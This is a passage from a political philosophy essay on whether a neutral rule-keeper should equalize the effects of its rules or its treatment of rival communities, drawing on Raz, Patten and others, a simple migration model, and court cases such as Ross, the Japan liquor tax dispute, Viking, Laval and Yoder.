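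Whether this ever ends depends on how much new inequality each offset creates. If each creates a tenth as much as it removes, an initial inequality of 100 units falls to 10, then 1, then 0.1. The offsets total about 111 units, only a ninth more than the first alone. If each creates as much as it removes, the inequality never shrinks, and if each creates more, it grows. A rule-keeper that could calculate the whole series in advance could adopt a single package of offsets at the start. So this objection shows that equal effects are unworkable in some cases, but it does not prove them impossible.

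Some losses are hard to offset. Sadurski grants that extra opportunities in sport, education or travel would hardly satisfy the person who cannot become a priest. Similarly, if the lesson on other communities leads a couple's children to leave the settlement, a grant for a new prayer hall roof does not make up for it. The offset might have to be of the same kind as the loss. For example, the rule-keeper could make schools in the trading city present religious life so attractively that as many children left the city as left the settlement. The city's parents would then complain for much the same reason the settlement's parents do now.

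Raz and Sadurski also disagree about how much there is to offset. Raz distinguished narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything that could affect its outcome, including food. He thought the competition between conceptions of the good was comprehensive because it involves "the whole of life, so to speak". A rule-keeper that agreed with him would have to track the effects of roads, hospitals and harbour fees as well as those of schools and temples. Sadurski replied that a dispute can be mostly confined to one domain, such as obscene books, and that the state can be neutral within that domain. He seems right about many individual disputes. But a community rarely declines because of one rule, and the effects of many small rules could add up even if none of them looks important in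 its own domain.

### Kymlicka and Arneson on free choice

A very capable rule-keeper might overcome these obstacles, but Kymlicka and Arneson raise a different sort of objection. In Patten's restatement of an argument from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish than if the law locked people into them. A fair distribution of resources also makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals know this and do not think they owe the losers compensation, so they evidently do not accept a general duty to produce equal effects.

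A government could keep a dull sect as large as a lively one by forbidding its members to leave. Governments have done such things, but this would override the choices that the liberties exist to protect. If this argument is right, equal effects are undesirable, and a more powerful rule-keeper would only make them easier to impose.

Arneson argued that neutralists never wanted equal effects. His *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) says they see neutrality as the natural extension of religious tolerance. A tolerant state lets every faith preach and lets people refuse to listen. Few would say that tolerance had failed because one church ended up with more members than another. In a passage that Tahzib quotes, Arneson treats it as obvious that no defender of neutrality would choose the version that requires equal effects. This slightly exaggerates the agreement among philosophers, because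 Tahzib names four who defend some form of that version.

Equal effects can also be unfair. Raz borrowed an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children each ask their father for support in a quarrel. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. The father is neutral in Montefiore's sense, but the younger child would find that neutrality strange. Similarly, when the trading city and the commune compete for a surgeon, a rule-keeper that helps both equally leaves the richer city ahead.

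The appeal to free choice is strongest when adults leave a community they know well. It is weaker for children, whose wishes depend partly on what the rule-keeper has required them to learn. It also depends on the assumption that individual choices ought to decide which communities survive, which the religious settlement rejects. Even someone who accepts that assumption has to decide the conditions under which people choose. People would be free to go whether they were offered a free ticket out, a loan for the fare or a year's wages on arrival, but the number who left would differ. Respect for choice rules out locking people in, but it isn't enough to settle which of these offers to make.

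The point about expensive tastes also has less force when the common rules create the expense. A settlement can reasonably pay for a pilgrimage that is expensive because the shrine is far away, but it has a better complaint if the pilgrimage is expensive because the common rules impose a toll at every border. Tahzib suggests that a defender of neutrality of effect could measure help in resources rather than satisfaction, so that nobody could claim more just for being hard to please. Tahzib also allows that personal responsibility may sometimes outweigh neutrality.

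### Defences of neutrality of effect

Most of these arguments are against requiring exactly equal effects. Tahzib points out that a state that can't guarantee equal effects may still have reason to avoid very unequal ones. On this view, it would be strange if a neutral state bore no responsibility when its policies foreseeably helped to destroy a way of life. The state should at least try to prevent, reduce or compensate for the worst effects. Tahzib, a perfectionist, offers this as the best version of an ideal he rejects.

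His proposal treats neutrality as a matter of degree. A state is more neutral the less it justifies its actions by controversial views of the good life, the less it intends to promote any of those views, and the less its actions advantage some reasonable views over others. Raz also allowed that neutrality comes in degrees, although Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate it.

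Tahzib considers but rejects a simpler test, which would forbid only effects that make it exceedingly difficult for some people to live by their conception of the good. In a large society, almost any law will make this exceedingly difficult for someone with unusual ideals, so few laws would pass the test. A test that forbade only effects that make a way of life virtually impossible would allow many serious disadvantages.

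In "Consequential Neutrality Revivified" (2014), Clarke defends a narrower version of neutrality of effect. As Tahzib quotes it, state action must not give some people greater opportunities than others to pursue their ideals. This version avoids most of Kymlicka's objection, because a sect whose members freely leave has not lost an opportunity. It is also close to a theory of equal opportunity, and Tahzib classes it as one.

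Degrees of neutrality are hard to compare. Suppose one rule sets back the religious settlement by ten units and no other community, while another sets back the settlement and the commune by six each. The largest gap between communities is smaller under the second rule, but the first does less total harm. To say which is more neutral, the rule-keeper needs a unit of hindrance and a way to combine the figures. Tahzib deliberately leaves the unit open.

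Some comparisons need neither. If a third rule would serve the same purpose as the first and set the settlement back by only five, with no burden on anyone else, it is less unequal on any reasonable measure. The lesson on other communities might be an example. The settlement's own teachers could give it to fifteen-year-olds, with an inspector in the room, instead of a visiting official giving it to seven-year-olds. If the children learned as much about their right to leave, the rule-keeper would have little reason to insist on the official.

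This gives neutrality of effect a modest role to which the arguments from impossibility do not apply. The argument from free choice still limits that role, because a rule-keeper should not trap people to make numbers more equal. How much a rule-keeper could equalize numbers without trapping anyone depends partly on arithmetic.

### A model of two communities

This model includes only the religious settlement and the trading city, each with half the population. Everyone has the same right to leave. In every generation, 20% of the settlement's people move to the city, and 5% of the city's people move to the settlement. Apart from this migration, each generation in both communities is the same size as the last.

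Out of 100 people, 50 start in the settlement. Ten leave and 2.5 arrive, so its share falls to 42.5%. In the next generation 8.5 leave and about 2.9 arrive, which brings it down to 36.9%. If *s* is the settlement's share, its share one generation later is

0.8*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.05 + 0.75*s*.

The share stops changing when *s* = 0.05 + 0.75*s*, which gives *s* = 0.2. At that point 20% of 20 people leave and 5% of 80 people arrive, so four people move each way. The long-run share is the arrival rate divided by the sum of the arrival and departure rates, here 5/25, and does not depend on the starting share.

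Small changes in these rates have a large effect on the settlement's long-run share of the population. If only 10% left the settlement in each generation, it would end with a third of the population. A compulsory lesson that raised that rate to 20% would cut its share to a fifth. Rawls thought a state could not avoid this kind of gradual influence.

Suppose leaving becomes difficult enough to bring both rates to 5%. The settlement's next share is then 0.95*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), which stays at one half. The city's rate was already 5%, so the change affects only the settlement's people. Of the ten who would have left in the first generation, 7.5 now stay where they do not want to be. The rule-keeper has kept the shares equal by doing what Kymlicka warns against.

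A cost that discouraged both groups in the same proportion would not even keep the settlement at one half. If it cut each rate to a quarter, to 5% and 1.25%, the settlement would still fall to 20%, only more slowly. The rule-keeper could instead try to attract more arrivals, since the settlement would stay at one half if 20% of the city's people moved there in each generation. But if it paid them to move, many would be living among the devout for the money, and the settlement's size would no longer be a measure of how many people believe in its way of life.

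Birth rates can reverse the result. Let the settlement's population double in each generation before anyone moves, while the city only replaces itself, and return to the original rates of 20% and 5%. The settlement's 50 people become 100, of whom 80 stay, and 2.5 arrive from the city. The city keeps 47.5 of its own people and gains 20. The settlement now has 82.5 people out of 150, or 55%. In general its next share is

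(1.6*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)) / (1 + *s*),

where the lower line is the growth of the whole population. Setting this equal to *s* gives *s*² − 0.55*s* − 0.05 = 0, and the positive solution is about 0.63.

| Settlement's share of the population | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% leave, 5% arrive | 50% | 42.5% | 36.9% | 32.7% | 20% |
| Exit costs bring both rates to 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
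| Exit costs cut each rate to a quarter | 50% | 48.1% | 46.4% | 44.7% | 20% |
| 20% leave, 5% arrive, settlement doubles first | 50% | 55% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63% |

The settlement's share would stay at exactly one half if its population grew by 50% before anyone moved. So with the same right of exit and the same rates of leaving, its share can shrink, hold steady or grow, depending on how many children people have.

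Whether exit hinders the growing settlement depends on the baseline. The settlement began with half of the population and has since gained 13 points. But if nobody had been able to leave, its share would have risen as its numbers doubled, to two thirds, then four fifths, and eventually nearly everyone. Compared with that outcome, exit has reduced its share by more than a third of the population. The settlement's elders and the city's council could both quote correct figures and disagree about which community the rule favours.

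The two measures of success can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the communities divide the land equally only once, at the start, with 50 plots each. After one generation of doubling, the settlement has 82.5 people on its 50 plots, or 0.61 of a plot each, and the city has 67.5 people on its 50, or 0.74 each. The settlement has become more popular, but its way of life has become harder to live, and it has lost more land per person than the city.

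The model keeps the rates fixed, although people may leave faster once a community starts to shrink, or more slowly once those inclined to leave have gone. It assumes that the children of people who left are no more likely to return than anyone else in the city. It has no third community for leavers to choose and no limit on growth, although a population that doubled every generation would soon run out of land. The figures are invented, and real communities differ widely in how many children they have and how many of those children stay.

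It also does not explain why anyone moves. Some of the 20% may leave because of the compulsory lesson, and others because wages are higher in the city or because they have fallen in love with someone there. To offset the effect of the lesson alone, a rule-keeper would have to know how many people would have left without it, and counting those who leave would not be enough to find that out.

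## Proposals for equal treatment and fair opportunity

A rule-keeper that cannot trace all the results of its rules could equalize what the rules give each community without trying to equalize the results. Patten compares the choice to that of a philanthropist supporting two worthy projects, who could either give each project whatever would bring the two closest to equal success or give both the same amount of money. Neutrality of treatment corresponds to giving equal amounts.

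### What a rule gives and what results from it

Suppose a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival one at 25%. Patten counts this as unequal treatment because the rates differ, even if the state has no wish to favour either way of life and no opinion about which is better, and even if the tax does not change how many people follow each. Similarly, a toll of 15% on the trading city's cloth and 25% on the religious settlement's prayer books would be unequal treatment even if the settlement bought as many prayer books as before.

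In another example, a local authority has always banned team sports on a field it owns. It lifts the ban and lets any group sign up to play any sport. Many residents want to play softball, and only a handful want to play cricket. The softball players now have somewhere to play, but the cricketers still can't find enough people for a game. Patten counts the new policy as neutral because everyone has the same permission. A harbour open to ships from every community would also be neutral in this sense, even though the city has a fleet and the settlement has almost no boats.

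So treatment can be equal without equal results, or the reverse. The two are still connected, because Patten counts a policy as helping a way of life if one can expect it to make that way of life more successful. He admits that his standard would be the same as neutrality of effect if help could be measured only by its results. He claims that another measure exists "in some cases at least", and money is the easiest case.

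It can also be hard to tell what a rule singles out. A toll on leather-bound books names no religion, but if only prayer books have leather covers, the settlement that uses them will pay nearly all of it. Someone must then decide whether the rule is about leather or prayer. The obvious way to decide is to ask why the rule-keeper adopted it, which is a question about its aim.

### Three strategies for equal treatment

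Patten describes three strategies, each of which the four communities could turn into a common rule. Under "privatization", a state makes general rules and otherwise neither helps nor hinders particular activities. His examples are basic liberties, the separation of church and state, and the market. The common rule might be that no community gets money from a common fund or pays a special tax. The trading city would be happy with this. The commune would complain that leaving surgeons' work to private choice means leaving it to the highest bidder. Patten grants that unpopular or expensive ways of life will do worse under such rules, but he considers privatization the purest form of neutral treatment.

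"Generic entanglement" means providing things that nearly everyone can use. A city fire service that protects a synagogue does not favour Judaism if it protects every other building too. The rule-keeper could likewise fight fires, floods and epidemics in all four communities. It could also patrol the borders, but the converting community would object that the patrols mostly protect other people from it. Patten calls schools a less pure case. He thinks they can teach knowledge and skills that are useful in many kinds of life, but parents in the settlement would say the compulsory lesson about other communities is no use for life there.

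Under "evenhandedness", the state gives each way of life the kind of support that suits it. A town that builds a skateboard park, for example, also does its best to provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts. The rule-keeper might deepen the city's harbour, build the commune a grain store and give the settlement a prayer hall. If the converting community then asked for a printing press, the commune would complain about paying for pamphlets that criticise how its members live. But a refusal would be hard to defend, since preaching does not take away anyone's opportunity to live as they wish. A request for cannon would be easier to refuse, because Patten does not think a state owes neutrality to conceptions of the good that deny others self-determination.

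### Patten's argument from fairness

Patten begins with Rawls's view that, once wealth is justly distributed, people who want extra public goods should pay taxes for them in proportion to the benefit they receive. Patten imagines a town that spends general taxes on an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. The town could point out that the facility is open to everyone, including people who take up lacrosse later. But residents who don't care for lacrosse have lost money they could have spent on their own aims.

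In a variation, the town puts a special tax on lacrosse to pay for schools. The tax still seems unfair, even though it pays for something everyone needs rather than for other people's luxuries. An income tax also leaves people with less to spend on their aims, but it does not single out one activity. Patten concludes that both lacrosse policies deny some people a fair opportunity for self-determination, the value on which he bases neutrality.

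A perfectionist might reply that a policy promoting a better way of life does not burden the people it changes. Patten answers that it will not change everyone. Those who don't change still pay for the policy, and their way of life may become more expensive as others abandon it. If the rule-keeper subsidized equal sharing and half the city's merchants joined the commune, the remaining merchants would pay for the subsidy and have fewer people to trade with.

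Other values can outweigh this unfairness. Patten considers how badly a policy would damage people's opportunities, how important its goal is, and whether a neutral policy could achieve it. He thinks a small subsidy that saved opera from extinction would be slightly unfair but defensible. The case for neutrality is stronger where a policy affects religion, family, sexuality or art, so a tax on prayer books would need a stronger justification than the same tax on silk. The silk merchants might object that trade is as central to their lives as prayer is to the lives of people in the settlement.

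The step from fair opportunity to equal treatment is the most disputable. Patten admits that a state can hardly claim to be impartial if it stands by while the strong attack the weak, and that some people will want it to aim for equal success. He replies that the town with the open field seems to have treated its cricketers fairly, and that people should take some responsibility for what they choose to value. But he concedes that neutrality of treatment "stands or falls" with resourcism, the view that justice concerns the resources people receive and not how well their lives then go. The commune would probably reject that view because it cares about how people end up.

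### Whether equal treatment can do without neutral reasons

In *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, a commentary on Patten's 2014 book, Lister (2015) asks whether equal treatment is enough if the state's justifications are not neutral. Patten had turned to equal treatment partly because a state could have neutral reasons for establishing an official church. Lister replies that neutral reasons may still be necessary, even though this example shows they are not sufficient.

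Lister points out that Patten requires equal treatment only against a background of just institutions, which Patten defines by fair opportunity for self-determination. A perfectionist could accept equal treatment but define the background as a fair opportunity to flourish. If flourishing required meaningful work, the perfectionist would judge an economy partly by how widely it offered such work. Similarly, a rule-keeper might decide that everyone deserves the chance to live among equals, cap incomes in all four communities, and then tax everything at a single rate. The tax would treat everyone equally, but the trading city would not consider the arrangement as a whole neutral.

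In *Equal Recognition*, Patten (2015) answered Lister and three other critics of his book of the same name. He still objects to perfectionism on grounds of fairness. Some people, rightly or wrongly, prefer leisure to meaningful work, and the perfectionist's rules might leave them with fewer resources for the life they want. Patten thinks this would be unfair whether or not the state's reasons were neutral. But the perfectionist has a different view of what people are due, so this answer will mostly persuade people who already agree with Patten about self-determination. A rule-keeper could avoid the problem by requiring both equal treatment and neutral reasons. This would rule out the income cap if its only justification was that equality makes life better.

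Lister also doubts that giving everyone the same always treats them as equals. A philanthropist who gives equal sums to a school in a rich neighbourhood and one in a poor neighbourhood may not show equal concern for the children. Patten replies that his standard applies to conceptions of the good and assumes a separate account of what justice requires for persons. On that view, no one could call equal tolls fair until the communities had a fair division of land.

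In the same exchange, Patten and the philosopher Jonathan Quong disagreed about people who take up worship on Tuesdays after a society has fairly settled its days of rest. Quong thought they should bear any disadvantage that results from their new preference. Patten thinks the rules must be fair at the time someone makes a claim, so the worshippers can ask for the rules to be updated, but not for more than their numbers justify. If Quong is right, a community founded a century after the common rules were set would have a weak claim to change them.

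### Equal opportunity

Another standard would equalize opportunity. Raz described it as giving everyone an equal ability to pursue and promote whatever ideal of the good they choose. The cricketers have the same permission as the softball players but much less opportunity, because they have no one to play against. The legal scholar Denise Réaume suggests that the town might owe them a "Cricket Appreciation Day" picnic or a match between visiting teams to attract new players, as De Vries (2020) reports in *Against hands-on neutrality*.

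Equal opportunity can be very demanding. A hermit needs only a hut, while a commune needs hundreds of people willing to share their income. To equalize their opportunities, the rule-keeper might have to find recruits for the commune. It could also make the hermit's life harder, but that would help nobody.

It is also unclear whose opportunities count. Parents in the settlement want the same chance to pass on their faith that city parents have to pass on their love of independence. This is a reason to excuse the settlement's children from the compulsory lesson, but those children would then have less chance than the city's children to choose another life.

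A more modest version guarantees everyone the same basic liberties and gives each community a hearing on the details of other rules. Suppose the rule-keeper counts the population every ten years to divide the land. The reason for the census is neutral, and any day would do. If officials choose the settlement's sabbath, its members may refuse to fill in the forms, and the settlement will lose land. Officials can see that another day would be better without judging the value of the sabbath. The settlement's complaint would be especially strong if officials had never asked, or if the same community lost out every time. A hearing doesn't help when every option is bad for someone.

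### Comparing land with isolation

Anyone who wants to give communities equivalent help has to say what makes help equivalent. De Vries distinguishes giving each person resources of equal value from giving each person whatever brings an equal benefit. Both methods usually rely on an unstated restriction, a point De Vries credits to an earlier critic named Martin. For example, a town that builds a skateboard park is supposed to compensate swimmers and squash players, but not people who would rather have a concert hall. People with no interest in sport must therefore help pay to make things fair among people who are interested in it.

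Dropping the restriction is expensive. In De Vries's example, a town of 25,000 builds a skateboard park for $360,000, and 1,000 people use it, so each receives $360. Giving the same amount to the 14,000 residents who play other sports would cost $5.04 million. Compensating another 9,000 who play no sport but have acceptable conceptions of the good would add $3.24 million, bringing the total compensation to 23 times the price of the park.

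Self-governing communities could avoid part of this problem. The rule-keeper could give each community the same sum per head and let it choose between a swimming pool and a prayer hall. But if everyone paid the same tax, each community would only get its own money back, less the cost of collecting it. If richer people paid more, the grant would redistribute wealth, and the city and the commune would again argue about whether that is just.

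The comparison is harder when the help is not money. Suppose the commune wants more farmland and the settlement wants the rule-keeper to close a road that brings in strangers. The commune has 1,000 members and receives land worth 100,000 coins, or 100 coins each. Closing the road costs the rule-keeper nothing, but it costs the city's carters 60,000 coins in longer journeys. The settlement, which has 2,000 members, would have given up land worth 400,000 coins to have the road closed. Per member, the help is worth nothing if measured by the rule-keeper's cost, 30 coins if measured by the carters' cost, and 200 coins if measured by what the settlement would have given up. The settlement has therefore received less than the commune by the first two measures and twice as much by the third.

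An auction might help. Patten draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality of resources, in which people with equal means bid for what they want. The communities could receive credits in proportion to their populations and bid for land, quiet roads and harbour space. The price of isolation would then depend on how much the city wanted the road, and nobody would have to judge how valuable isolation is. But if the settlement regards separation from outsiders as a duty to God, it might spend all its credits on closing roads and have none left for farmland.

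Lister considers a measure that needs no prices, the distance between the actual rules and the rules each community would like best. With more than two communities, he suggests one could minimize the total distance. In Iwasa's example, where three communities want levels of −4, 1 and 6, choosing 1 gives the smallest total. One community gets exactly what it wants, and the other two are each five units away. Lister rejects distance as the main test because religious freedom should not be restricted just to bring the rules closer to what its opponents want.

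Equal treatment is therefore easiest to judge when communities receive different amounts of the same thing, such as different toll rates. Land and isolation can be compared only roughly. But if the rule-keeper gave the commune land and refused even to discuss the settlement's road, that would be unequal by almost any measure.

### Withdrawing support and drawing lots

A rule-keeper could avoid many of these comparisons by giving less support. Balint (2015), in *Identity Claims*, treats neutrality as an ideal that can guide a state even though no state can fully reach it. The range of ways of life changes, so a state has to keep reviewing its policies. A Sunday day of rest may be neutral between several Christian churches but stop being neutral when people of other faiths arrive. The state can then extend its support to the newcomers or withdraw it from everyone, and Balint usually prefers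 withdrawal.

Balint argues that a state could stop recognizing marriage and register partnerships instead. This would include same-sex couples, as well as people in other kinds of relationship who have not yet asked for recognition. His main reason is that modern states change slowly and know too little about how their citizens live. If they help only those who ask, they will miss people who are less eloquent or have not yet noticed their disadvantage.

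Lægaard (2020), in *Accommodating toleration*, objects that it is unclear what counts as a "hands off" state. Private employers may forbid headscarves, and a state that wants to protect religious freedom has to interfere with those employers. Something similar could happen if the rule-keeper gave up the common harbour and the city bought it. The city could then charge the commune's boats whatever it liked, and the rule-keeper would have to step in again to keep the harbour open to all.

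Withdrawing only some support can also increase inequality. Lægaard notes that if a majority will not give up its official church, ending the smaller benefits that minority religions receive would reduce state support but leave those religions further behind. Balint similarly accepts that if voters will not let the state stop recognizing marriage, the state should recognize same-sex marriages too. Lægaard concludes that neutrality is as much about equality as about freedom. *Respecting multiculturalism?*, another response to Balint, defends special rights for minorities on grounds that include freedom and citizenship, two values he shares.

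Lægaard also observes that Balint's argument from ignorance is practical. The argument would be weaker if applied to a superintelligent rule-keeper, which might know what every household needed. But the rule-keeper would have to learn a great deal about people's lives to know this, and a settlement that wants little contact with outsiders might prefer less help and more privacy.

De Vries opposes compensation but recommends a lottery when two policies would serve a public purpose equally well. If a state can afford either an art museum or an opera house to attract tourists, and three million people want the museum while one million want the opera house, the museum should get a 75% chance. People who care about neither do not have to compensate the losers. The rule-keeper could use such a lottery to choose between two equally useful sites for a bridge. It could not use one to settle a dispute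 over the right of exit, because keeping that right and abolishing it do not serve the same purpose equally well.

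## Court rulings that separate a rule's purpose from its effects

A rule-keeper would have to apply its standard of neutrality to actual disputes. Judges often have to do something similar, deciding whether a rule that singles nobody out is acceptable when it burdens some groups far more than others. The closest parallels to the common rules are those that limit what states or countries may do to one another. Similar questions arise when a country's general laws burden a religious minority.

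### California's pork law

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not obstruct that trade in certain ways even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how far the doctrine protects farmers in one state from laws based on the moral views of voters in another.

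California voters adopted Proposition 12 in 2018. It forbids the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs "confined in a cruel manner", or from their immediate offspring, wherever the pigs are raised, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *Supreme Court Decides National Pork Producers, et al. v. Ross et al* (2023). The rule is the same for every farmer, but California imports almost all its pork, so most of the farmers who had to rebuild their barns were in other states. They complained that the law would force them to change how they worked far beyond California, according to The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch's Ruling Against the Pork Industry Contained a Telling Confession*.

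The producers lost by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Court held that the lower courts were right to dismiss a complaint that did not allege purposeful discrimination against out-of-state businesses. The majority still considered effects relevant, because a law's practical results can reveal a discriminatory purpose hidden by its wording.

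An older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), gives effects a larger role by allowing a court to strike down an even-handed law whose burden on trade between states clearly exceeds its local benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, thought judges could not apply this test to Proposition 12 because they would have to weigh the cost to farmers against Californians' objection to cruelty, and the two have no common unit. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The other six thought a heavy enough burden could sometimes defeat a law with an innocent purpose, although two of them did not think the producers had shown such a burden.

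Suppose the religious settlement bans the sale of bread baked on its sabbath, wherever the bakery is. The commune's bakery works all week and loses its best customers. If only purpose matters, the commune must show that the settlement meant to hurt outside bakers, which it probably did not. If burdens matter too, the rule-keeper must weigh the bakery's lost trade against the settlement's interest in keeping its sabbath.

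### Japan's liquor tax and the aim-and-effect test

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agree not to tax products "so as to afford protection to domestic production". Japan taxed shochu, a spirit made mostly in Japan, at lower rates than vodka, whisky and brandy. The rates depended on the type of drink, so a foreign distiller of shochu would also have paid the lower rate. The European Communities, Canada and the United States complained that the tax still protected Japanese distillers.

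Japan and the United States both favoured an "aim-and-effect" test, under which a tax would break the rule only if it was meant to protect domestic producers and did so. Japan concluded that its tax passed, while the United States concluded that it failed.

The WTO panel that first heard the case rejected the test. Legislators usually have several aims, and it is unclear whether the words of the statute, an official report or one member's speech should count as evidence of them. A complaining country may not be able to get the records. The test would also have let governments avoid the treaty's list of exceptions, which requires them to prove, for example, that a health measure is necessary.

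In *Japan* (1996), the WTO Appellate Body agreed that protection is "not an issue of intent". If a tax protects domestic producers, it does not matter whether legislators wanted it to. A tax can also violate the treaty without measurably affecting the volume of imports, because the treaty protects equal conditions of competition. The judges would instead look for protection in "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure".

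Japan's liquor taxes failed two legal tests. Shochu and vodka were similar enough that any higher tax on the import was unlawful. For looser substitutes such as whisky, the complaining countries had to show that the drinks competed with shochu, that the difference in tax was more than trivial, and that it protected domestic producers. A very large difference could itself be evidence of protection.

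This approach resembles Patten's neutrality of treatment, since it looks at what the rule gives each side. Judges can apply it because a tax schedule is easier to examine than a legislator's intentions, but they still need a measure of equality. Japan pointed out that tax made up about a fifth of what drinkers spent on either shochu or imported whisky. The panel compared the tax per litre and per degree of alcohol, and by those measures the rates differed widely.

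The judges also needed evidence about effects to decide whether the drinks competed. Japan analysed twenty years of household spending and found no sign that the price of whisky affected how much shochu people bought. The European side replied that one could use such data to "prove" that shochu drinking in Japan depended on cucumber production in France, since unrelated things often rise together over time.

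The complaining countries used a survey of 400 shochu drinkers. The share choosing shochu fell from 65% to 37% when whisky and other brown spirits were priced 500 yen a bottle lower. Japan objected that respondents could not choose beer or sake, and compared this to making people choose between a hamburger and ice cream. It would be much harder to measure whether a compulsory lesson had made people less devout than to measure the effect of drink prices in a country with good statistics.

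### Viking and Laval

European Union law lets companies set up business or provide services in any member country. These freedoms are the same for companies from every member country, but they matter most to those that can save money by crossing a border.

The European Court of Justice's *International Transport Workers' Federation v Viking Line ABP* (2007) concerned the *Rosella*, a Finnish ferry that sailed between Helsinki and Tallinn. It was losing money to Estonian ships with cheaper crews, so its owner, Viking, wanted to register it in Estonia and pay Estonian wages. The Finnish seamen's union threatened to strike. An international federation of 600 unions asked its members not to negotiate with Viking, which made it hard for the company to reach an agreement with an Estonian union.

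Viking sued in an English court, which asked the European judges whether to assess the unions' action by its intention or its objective effects. They never answered this directly, but their test used both. Whatever the union wanted, the strike restricted Viking's freedom because it would make the move less attractive or even pointless. The union could then justify the restriction by its purpose, such as protecting workers, if the strike suited that purpose and went no further than necessary. The English court had to find out whether jobs were really at risk and whether the union had tried milder methods.

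The judges were more sceptical of the federation. When a member union asked, the federation had to act against any ship registered outside its owner's country, even if the country of registration protected workers better. A policy designed only to protect workers would presumably not have covered such a ship. Here, as in the WTO case, the rule's design helped judges test its stated purpose without having to determine anyone's private motives.

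A second dispute began when Laval, a Latvian company, sent workers to renovate a school in Vaxholm, Sweden. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, cites estimates that the workers earned about 40% less than Swedish builders. Talks over pay failed, and Swedish unions blockaded the company's sites.

In the European Court of Justice's *Laval un Partneri Ltd v Svenska Byggnadsarbetareförbundet* (2007), the unions lost more clearly than in *Viking*. EU law already guaranteed workers sent abroad a set of minimum protections, and the judges held that unions could not blockade a foreign company to get more. Sweden had no legal minimum wage, because it left pay to negotiation. The judges thought foreign companies therefore could not tell beforehand what they would have to pay.

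The judges also found discrimination in a Swedish law that limited strikes against employers who had already signed an agreement with another union. The limit did not protect companies whose agreements came from abroad, so Laval, which had signed one in Latvia, was in the same position as a Swedish company with no agreement. The judges thought that treating the two alike was unfair to Laval. A Swedish builder might reply that the two companies were alike, because a Latvian agreement does nothing to protect Swedish wages. To settle this under a standard of equal treatment, a court has to decide which differences between companies matter.

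### Scharpf's argument about market rules

These rulings may have weighed more heavily on countries whose economies depend on strong unions and negotiated wages. In *The asymmetry of European integration*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2009) argues that the EU's market freedoms suit countries with relatively unregulated markets, such as Britain, but tend to undermine the institutions of continental Europe and Scandinavia.

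In *Dassonville* (1974), the European Court of Justice decided that any national trading rule that might hinder trade between member countries, even indirectly or potentially, counted as a restriction, without proof of a protectionist purpose. *Cassis* (1979) let governments defend such rules on the basis of public goals such as health, but they had to prove that the rules were necessary.

Companies that want to do business across borders have a reason to sue and the money to do it, while people who are content with their country's rules have nothing to sue about. Judges therefore see an unrepresentative sample of the interests involved, and each victory encourages someone to challenge another rule. Scharpf thinks this would happen even if the judges had no preference for free markets.

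Judges can strike down a national rule but cannot write a European one to replace it, because that requires agreement among governments with very different interests. Reversing a judgment about the treaties is harder still, because every member country has to ratify the change. Sweden could have complied with *Laval* by adopting a legal minimum wage, which few other countries would have found difficult. But Swedes had set wages by collective agreement since the 1930s, so the same requirement was harder on them.

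If Scharpf is right, this is a clear example of neutral aims with unequal effects. One reply is that governments chose the result. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik explains European integration by the economic interests of the larger countries, and Nicolas Jabko emphasizes the European Commission's success in winning support for the idea of the market. If they are right, different politicians could reverse the trend. Scharpf accepts that both factors played a part, but says earlier judgments had already weakened governments that wanted to resist.

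James Caporaso and Sidney Tarrow reply that the judges have also helped people who are not business owners, by protecting migrant workers, enforcing equal pay for men and women, and letting patients claim for treatment abroad. Scharpf agrees, but thinks many of these rights make it easier to enter or leave a national welfare system without supporting the solidarity that funds it. In one case, Austrian taxpayers had to fund German medical students who had failed to qualify for a place at home. The commune has a similar problem with the surgeons it has trained.

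EU laws on workplace safety, consumer protection and the environment are also often strict. Scharpf argues that this is because the judges usually accept national rules on these subjects, so countries with high standards can keep them until the others agree to something as good. His theory therefore predicts erosion in only some areas, which makes it more credible but narrower than its conclusion.

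Social Europe's *How To Create A Real European Social Market Economy* (2015) argues that the EU is not averse to social welfare, citing the EU's treaty goal of a "social market economy". This would answer a claim that the EU meant to weaken unions, but Scharpf's complaint is about effects.

Judgments are good evidence that Swedish unions lost a particular means of pressure. They can't show how much this loss changed wages or union membership, since new technology or a recession could have the same effect. A superintelligent rule-keeper could avoid part of Scharpf's problem, because it would not have to wait for lawsuits and might be able to replace the rules it struck down. But to do this, it would need much more power over the communities than a court has.

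### Amish schooling and the peyote case

A general law may affect religious communities differently from others by forbidding something their faith requires. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Amish parents stopped sending theirs after eighth grade, at about fourteen, because they believed high school would draw the children into a worldly life. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the parents were entitled to an exemption.

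In Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law that is neutral on its face can still violate religious freedom if it burdens religion too heavily, unless the state has a strong enough reason. The Amish parents did not have to show that Wisconsin disliked the Amish. The justices accepted that education mattered, but thought that one or two more years of school would add little to the practical training Amish children received at home.

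The judgment relied partly on an expert on the Amish, who testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy their community. The Amish have since grown quickly, but with the exemption in place, so the expert's prediction has not been tested.

In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court took a much narrower view. Oregon had refused unemployment pay to two men whose employer fired them for taking peyote, an illegal drug, in a Native American Church ceremony. The justices ruled for Oregon, holding that a neutral law that applies generally does not have to exempt people whose religion it burdens and needs only a rational connection to a legitimate goal. They wrote that requiring a compelling reason for every such law would be "courting anarchy", because believers could demand exemptions from almost any civic duty, including vaccination.

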